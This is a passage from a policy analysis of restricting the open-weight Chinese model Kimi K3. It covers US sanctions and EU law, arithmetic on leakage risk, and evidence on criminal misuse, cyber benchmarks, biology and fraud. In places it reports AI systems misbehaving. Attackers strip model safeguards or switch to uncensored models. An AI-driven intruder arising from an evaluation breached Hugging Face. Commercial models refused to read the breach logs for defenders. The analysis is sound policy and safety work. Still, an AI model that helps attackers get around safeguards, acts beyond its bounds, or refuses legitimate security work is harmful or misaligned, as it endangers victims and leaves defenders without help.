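It is unclear whether the exemption covers weights. K3 is a finished set of files that anyone can download, and the phrase about format is broad. But everything on the list is something people read, watch or listen to, and a court that saw weights as a machine part might not extend the list to them. The Treasury has long read the exemption narrowly, as covering only material that is complete before the transaction, but since 2024 judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. Even a broad reading would leave much of Moonshot's business outside the exemption, because engineering help for an American cloud, or a paid agreement to develop a special version of K3, is a service and not a finished publication.

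### *Van Loon v. Treasury*

The same act applies only to property in which a foreigner has an interest. Six users of Tornado Cash relied on this limit when they challenged the sanctions, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The court held that the programs that run the payment pools are not property, because nobody controls them and so nobody can own them. The Treasury therefore had no power to block them. It could still sanction people and organisations, and the ruling did not cover programs that their developers can alter.

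Moonshot has a stronger claim to K3 than anyone had to those pools. It controls the official pages on Hugging Face, and its licence requires large providers to get a separate agreement. A court would probably find a foreign interest in K3, although whether copyright protects weights is unsettled. A model under a permissive licence, which lets anyone use and sell it without asking, is closer to the Tornado Cash code, particularly once the copy belongs to an American company. The Fifth Circuit's rulings bind only the federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

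### The draft order on hosting

The hosting order that the White House considered in 2025 would have had trouble with several of these limits. The president needs a statute to impose a security guarantee and liability for breaches on private companies, and the most likely one is the 1977 act. If the order applied to hubs, opponents would argue that it indirectly regulated the import of informational materials. That argument is weaker for an inference provider that already has the files, because the answers it sells are produced in the United States. But opponents could rely more on *Van Loon* in that provider's case, because the government would have to identify the foreign property the provider was using.

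Liability raises a free-speech problem that a simple ban does not. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. Under that rule, a bookseller would sell only the few books he had inspected, so the public would lose lawful books as well. A hub made liable for every flaw in a model would likewise host only the few models it had inspected. The analogy again requires a court to treat weights as speech, and *Smith* was a criminal case, so a rule on civil damages might survive.

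Section 230 would be another obstacle, because it generally prevents courts from holding a website liable as the publisher of something another person posted, and an executive order can't override it. A hub that stores Moonshot's files could probably rely on it if a customer sued. A provider that runs the model arguably helps create the answers, so it would have less protection.

The coercion doctrine would matter least, because the order would be a formal rule that companies could challenge openly. It would matter more if officials left the draft unpublished and told cloud companies, one by one, that they would be wise to follow it anyway.

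A statute like the 2024 TikTok law would avoid the exemption, the property question and Section 230, leaving only the First Amendment as an obstacle. Congress could strengthen its position against a First Amendment challenge by holding hearings and recording evidence about particular models.

### Hosts and models in the European Union

European law deals with hosts more explicitly. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, a hosting company is not liable for illegal content that its users store unless it knows about it. Once it knows, it must quickly remove or disable the content. A sufficiently precise and well-founded complaint counts as knowledge. Governments may not make hosts monitor everything they store. K3's Chinese origin alone does not make it illegal content; some EU or national law would have to make the model, or the way somebody offers it, unlawful.

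In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the app of the Chinese AI service DeepSeek to Apple and Google as illegal content because it sent German users' data to China without adequate protection. The two companies had to assess the report and decide whether to block the app. The report did not affect DeepSeek's weights, which a German company can run without sending data anywhere.

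European users whose content a host removes have more rights than Rosado had against Facebook. The host must give reasons. Larger platforms must also run a free complaints system and take part when a user takes a dispute to an approved out-of-court body, whose decision isn't binding. These rights also apply when the host acts under its own terms of service, so a publisher doesn't have to prove that an official was behind the removal.

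The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts its duties on developers. It excuses those who release a general-purpose model openly from some paperwork, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Models that pose "systemic risk" lose this exemption. The act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Biden rule and the Chinese draft. K3 very probably exceeds the EU threshold. Its licence would rule out the exemption anyway, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines do not count a licence as open if some commercial users need separate permission. Moonshot would therefore have to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and appoint a representative in the EU.

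Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine such developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require them to restrict or withdraw a model. The act places almost no duties on hubs, because its rules for distributors cover finished AI systems, chiefly high-risk ones, and a set of weights is only a model. Under the guidelines, people who retrain a model generally don't take on its developer's duties unless they use more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the Commission ordered a model off the market and Moonshot refused, a regulator could argue that the files had become illegal content and notify the hubs under the Digital Services Act. Nobody appears to have tested using the two laws together in this way.

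### Orders across borders

The United States can order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove K3 from its servers everywhere. Forcing Alibaba's ModelScope to do the same would be harder, because an American court needs some connection between the site and the United States to hear a case, and then a way to enforce its judgment. Alibaba has both to a degree, since its shares trade in New York and it rents out computing power in American data centres, so Washington could threaten that business. But under rules from 2021, China's commerce ministry can forbid Chinese companies to obey foreign laws that it considers unjustified, and a company that obeys anyway can face lawsuits at home. Alibaba could therefore be unable to comply with both countries' laws.

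American states face a smaller version of this. New Jersey's law on gun files applies to a Texas company that sends them to someone in New Jersey, and the Texas company Defense Distributed now screens its online customers. Courts in the two regions spent years disputing which should hear the case. The Fifth Circuit asked for it to be returned to Texas, but New Jersey's federal court repeatedly refused. The Supreme Court petition also raises this dispute.

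Courts in different countries have disagreed about whether a removal order may apply outside the court's own country. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court told Google to remove a company's websites from search results worldwide, and a federal court in California then barred enforcement of the order in the United States, citing Section 230. In 2019 the EU's highest court held that European privacy law does not require Google to remove links worldwide. A week later, in a case about Facebook, it held that EU law does not forbid national courts to issue worldwide orders. In 2024 an Australian judge refused to extend an order requiring the social network X to hide a video of a stabbing from all its users. X had blocked the video for users in Australia, who could get around the block with a VPN. The judge thought that other countries would probably ignore a worldwide order.

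## What leakage to individuals does to the risk

An order that survived every legal challenge would still leave copies of Kimi K3 on ModelScope, on private servers and with anyone who had already downloaded the files. Even if nine in ten users gave up the model, the risk would probably fall by less than nine-tenths. The people who gave it up would probably be much less dangerous, on average, than those who kept it, because someone planning serious harm has more reason than a hobbyist to keep looking for a copy.

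### Adding up the remaining risk

To estimate what remains, sort the users into groups. For each group, multiply its share of the original risk (s) by the share of the group that keeps access (k), then add up the results:

remaining risk = s₁k₁ + s₂k₂ + s₃k₃ + …

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Group | Share of the original risk | Share that keeps access | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
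| Casual users | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Criminal groups | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| States | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| All users | 100% | | 58% |

Almost all the users are casual, so about nine in ten have gone, yet 58% of the risk is still there.

The remaining risk depends most on how readily criminals give up K3. If they gave it up as readily as they seem to have given up Tornado Cash, where illicit deposits fell by 77%, the remaining risk would be about 35% instead of 58%. Persuading every casual user to stop would lower the 58% by only three points.

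The formula doesn't account for the fact that some people who lose the model will switch to another one. A model's marginal risk is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do without it, and a restriction can't remove more than that. In the example, the restriction removes 42% of the risk, but it would remove only 21% if the people who lost K3 could do half as much harm with the next-best model. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

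In a paper written as a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang wants developers to describe possible attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money, and how long they will keep trying. A rule on hubs and clouds mainly increases the infrastructure and money a user needs, and does nothing to stop a patient expert who already has a suitable server.

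### When one success is enough

Adding up shares makes sense for fraud, where twice as many fraudsters do roughly twice as much damage. If one person could start a pandemic, the important figure is the chance that at least one person succeeds. When n people have the model and each has the same independent chance p of success, that chance is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all of them fail.

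Nobody knows p for any real group, so these numbers are only illustrations. If 10,000 people have the model and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. A rule that cuts the number of people to 1,000 lowers this to about 10%, a large reduction for a rule that leaks. But if the risk comes from 100 determined people, each with a 1 in 100 chance, and all of them keep access, the chance stays at 63%. If both groups exist, the rule lowers the combined chance from 87% to 67%.

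Marginal risk matters here too. Suppose each of the 100 determined people would have a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe without the model and a 1% chance with it. Taking the model away from all of them would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 63% to 55%.

The formula also assumes that people succeed or fail independently. If all 100 would get stuck at the same laboratory step, the chance that at least one succeeds is lower than 63%, and guarding that step may do more good than guarding the model.

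### Who misuses AI models

Most documented misuse involves closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, scams and biological misuse. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) summarises the hacking cases. A Russia-aligned spying operation attacked more than 20 government and defence organisations. Associates of the criminal group ShinyHunters took over 2,100 cloud access tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. Two undergraduates in China ran a system that found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month. A lone activist used stolen account keys to attack European political parties.

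The activist would be hard to place in the table above. Anthropic concluded that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. If so, some people who look like casual users can do as much harm as a criminal group, and the casual users' share of the risk should be higher. But Anthropic wrote that these were its most notable cases, not typical ones.

Criminals often get access to models without paying the provider or giving their names. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over models other people have left exposed, then uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. Google found that Xanthorox, an underground service sold as an independent model, relied on commercial ones. Attackers like these could get around a cloud's identity checks by using somebody else's account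 or machine, so most criminal groups would plausibly keep access.

A few criminals pay for open models that give them almost no help. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports on the leaked source code of one "hacker AI" service. The service ran an open model from the French company Mistral, and the model's answers repeated public articles on cybersecurity. The advertised virus-writing feature did not exist. About 200 of the service's more than 4,000 registered users had paid.

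Open models probably account for a larger share of criminals' AI use than reports from Axios and Anthropic suggest. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that attackers used mostly closed models, based on logs that Cisco Talos, a security company, collected after the attackers accidentally left them behind. But those logs came from machines running tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, so closed models were bound to dominate. Anthropic, likewise, can report only on its own customers, and someone who runs GLM 5.2 offline appears in no company's records.

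The traces left in an attack seldom show whether the attacker used an open or a closed AI model. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described criminal attack code for a previously unknown flaw, the first such code that Google believes was developed with AI. Google found it before the criminals could use it in a planned mass attack. Google did not think its own Gemini model was used. It inferred the use of AI partly from the code's style, which alone does not show whether the model was open or closed.

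### Skill as a limit

The Talos logs are the best evidence on how much an attacker's own skill matters. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) reports that novices could produce malware that technically worked, but couldn't improve it much. Skilled attackers used the same tools to build sophisticated malware. The models' refusals stopped few people at either skill level.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, makes a related distinction for open models between the many users who will lack the skill or motive to remove the safeguards and the highly motivated attackers it is concerned with. People who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards. One attacker in the Talos logs instead switched from a model that refused to an uncensored one, which did the work.

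If skill still decides how much harm a person can do, a ban leaves most of the risk in place, because the people who drop out after it pose little of that risk. Skill may be starting to matter less. Anthropic says that lone individuals can now create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier, according to a news report carried by the radio station WDBO. Anthropic's cases are compatible with the Talos logs, because undergraduates who can set up a system to look for software flaws around the clock are hardly novices. Skill will matter even less as models do more of the work themselves. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reports that hackers are becoming "AI agent babysitters".

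### What open models add to cyberattacks

Before Moonshot released K3's weights, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well the model could attack computers. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, K3 scored 32% and GLM 5.2 scored 24%, with credit for partial progress. K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is to run any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine, whereas the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average (CAISI, 2026).

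The two institutes also asked K3 to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM 5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real companies would be harder targets.

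A private test supports the same conclusion. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 kept track of long attacks much better than GLM 5.2 but had no verified successes on the hardest set of problems.

In July, K3 added little for an attacker who could already use the best closed models. CAISI tested those models with their safeguards switched off, but the public versions refuse some requests, so for an ordinary criminal the gap between K3 and the closed models may be narrower than the scores imply. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For someone banned by Anthropic or OpenAI, K3 was the strongest model available without a monitored account. K3.1 Pro has since replaced it, so K3's limits in July are not a reliable guide to the limits of open models now.

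Open models also make attacks cheaper. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. An attacker paying $1.19 per attempt can try thousands of targets and accept a low success rate.

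A model of K3's size still needs a data-centre server, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) predicts that most of the risk from the largest open models will come from well-resourced attackers. These attackers are also the most likely to keep access after a ban.

### Biology

In August 2025 OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on the practical knowledge biologists need to troubleshoot experiments. Zhang reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both already public, did about as well, and the best models came within five points of human experts' estimated score.

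gpt-oss-120b added very little risk beyond that of K2 and R1. But if every developer compares its new model only with the last open release, each increase looks small, even though ten small increases can add up to a large one. Comparing a new model with a world that had no open models would give a much higher figure. A government deciding whether to restrict one model needs to know how much risk it adds to that of existing open models. To decide whether to restrict every model above some level of ability, a government needs the comparison with no open models.

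Answering questions about lab work is also easier than doing it. In a trial that the research group Active Site published in 2026, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the trial is weak evidence about novices today. It does suggest that in 2025 the danger came mostly from people who already had training.

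Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warned against taking this as proof of safety. The machine-learning professor David Krueger made a similar point about tests, telling Canada's parliament that they can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang).

Leakage matters less if the model never learned the dangerous knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which developers removed biological material from the training data. Some greatly reduced what the model knew about dangerous biology, even after later retraining, though OpenAI found that one version of the method did not work for gpt-oss. Only the developer can filter the training data, and only before release. A hub or a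 cloud can at most refuse to carry models whose developers have not filtered it.

### Fraud and sexual images

Fraud needs a much less capable model than an attack on Chrome does. In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues, 54% of the people who received a deceptive email written entirely by AI clicked on its link, the same rate as for emails by human experts and well above the 12% for ordinary spam. The experiment used that year's closed models. Since models that run on a gaming card trail the best ones by about a year, a fraudster can probably produce similar emails at home today. Removing K3 from American clouds would hardly affect this kind of fraud, and removing every small model from Hugging Face would not delete the copies people already have.

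Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common means of making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, counted 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before.

Many of the people who make sexual images of women they know appear to be casual users. In January 2026 the social network X allowed its chatbot Grok to edit photographs on request, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. Grok is a closed service, but the episode shows how many people will do this when the tool is easy to use. Each image harms somebody, so fewer users means less harm. If casual users caused 80% of the harm and only 10% of them kept access,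 while all other users kept theirs, 28% of the harm would remain. Organised offenders who make images of child abuse are more like the criminals in the first table, since they trade models on forums and run them at home.

### What a ban takes away from investigators

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. Companies can use records like these to warn victims and pass evidence to the police. If a ban drove K3's users away from American providers, investigators would not have such records.

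Suppose 100 criminals use K3 through American providers, whose monitoring would catch 30 of them. If a ban persuades 30 to give up and the other 70 move somewhere nobody is watching, it stops no more criminals than monitoring would have, and lawful customers lose the model. Real monitoring is less effective than this example suggests, because criminals whose accounts are closed can open new ones, and Google has found groups that automate this. Some K3 providers also promise to keep no records, so banning them would sacrifice little monitoring.

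### The Hugging Face breach

Defenders lose something too, as Hugging Face's experience in July shows. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an AI-driven intruder that got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and keys, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the attack had come from an evaluation of its own models.

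Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 to investigate the attack because commercial models (apparently Anthropic's, according to Fortune, 2026) had refused to read the logs. The investigation took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen passwords in the logs never left Hugging Face's systems. Stan reports that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on television, "We defended ourselves with an open model."

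Hugging Face wrote that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other companies to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. Cisco Talos suggests that security teams measure how often hosted models refuse their requests, and send the refused requests to a local model.

The Hugging Face case alone can't show how much defenders in general would lose. Hugging Face has unusually good staff and hardware, and an American open model might have managed the job. Vetted access to closed models could also fill part of the gap. Uren notes that Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programmes give leading security firms models suited to this work, but a hospital with two IT staff is unlikely to be included in either. A ban could exempt security work, but a hub or cloud would then have to decide who counts as a defender, and Hugging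 Face's trouble began because models could not make that distinction.

### What a few months are worth

Even a leaky restriction may give defenders time to prepare. UK AISI uses the term "preparation time" for the gap between the release of the best closed models and the release of open models that match them. In its tests, GLM 5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI (2026) got similar results, with GLM 5.2 matching a closed model released four months earlier on cyber skills and one released six months earlier on general ability. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, performance in those areas would increase by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8 in four to seven months.

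That gap exists without any restriction, so it does not measure what a restriction achieves. A better measure would be how much longer a restriction makes a given group wait for the same level of ability. If American hubs and clouds dropped K3, and an open model they could still carry matched its test scores four months later, the rule would have delayed that level of ability by at most four months for people who obeyed it, and not at all for people who got K3 from ModelScope. Officials could make this comparison afterwards, because test scores and release dates are public.

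How much a delay helps depends on what defenders do during it. Suppose a model can attack 10,000 computers through a known flaw, and their owners repair 20% of the remaining vulnerable machines each month. After three months about 5,100 are still vulnerable, so the delay has nearly halved the damage. If the owners repair only 2% a month, about 9,400 are still vulnerable and the delay has prevented very little damage.

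Installing fixes matters because many attacks use flaws that already have one. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes an attack system that exploited such flaws with no human involved. Defenders are also finding flaws faster. According to Uren, Linux kernel developers disclosed 442 in three days in July, probably found with AI. Attackers can also learn from each disclosure where to look, so a few months' delay is most useful to organisations that install updates quickly.

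In biology, defences take years to build. Suppose each of the 100 determined people in the earlier example has a 1% chance of success each year they have the model. A three-month delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe in the first year from 63% to 53%. The delay is worth having, but the yearly chance then returns to 63% unless somebody used the three months to tighten a safeguard, such as companies' checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

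Delaying the release of open models also hurts defenders. Zhipu released GLM 5.2 on 16 June, a month before Hugging Face needed it for an investigation. If a rule had held new open models back for three months, Hugging Face would have had to use an older one.

### Where partial control helps most and least

Partial control helps most against harms that large numbers of casual users cause, such as sexual images of classmates and colleagues. Making the tool hard to find prevents much of this harm, because thousands of people lose interest and the few who persist do less harm than those thousands would have. Hubs, app stores and payment companies matter more than clouds here, because the models run on home computers.

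Controlling the spread of a model has moderate value against cyberattacks by criminals of middling skill, particularly for models as large as K3 that need expensive machines. Most of the benefit comes in the months before a smaller model catches up, and it shrinks if the same criminals already use stolen accounts on better closed models. Control does little against fraud, because older and smaller models are good enough for it.

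Restrictions on American intermediaries are least useful against states, which can get model files and servers whatever Hugging Face and Amazon do. China's government, for example, can ask Moonshot for its models directly.

The effect of partial control is hardest to judge for biological attack. If the danger comes from a few trained people, partial control does almost nothing to prevent the worst harm on the list. If it comes from a great many untrained people, each with a tiny chance of success, cutting their number helps a lot. The 2025 trial suggests that untrained people did not yet gain much from models, but better models could change that. If a better model raised each casual user's chance of causing a catastrophe tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, cutting the number of users from 10,000 to 1,000 would lower the overall chance from near certainty to 63%.
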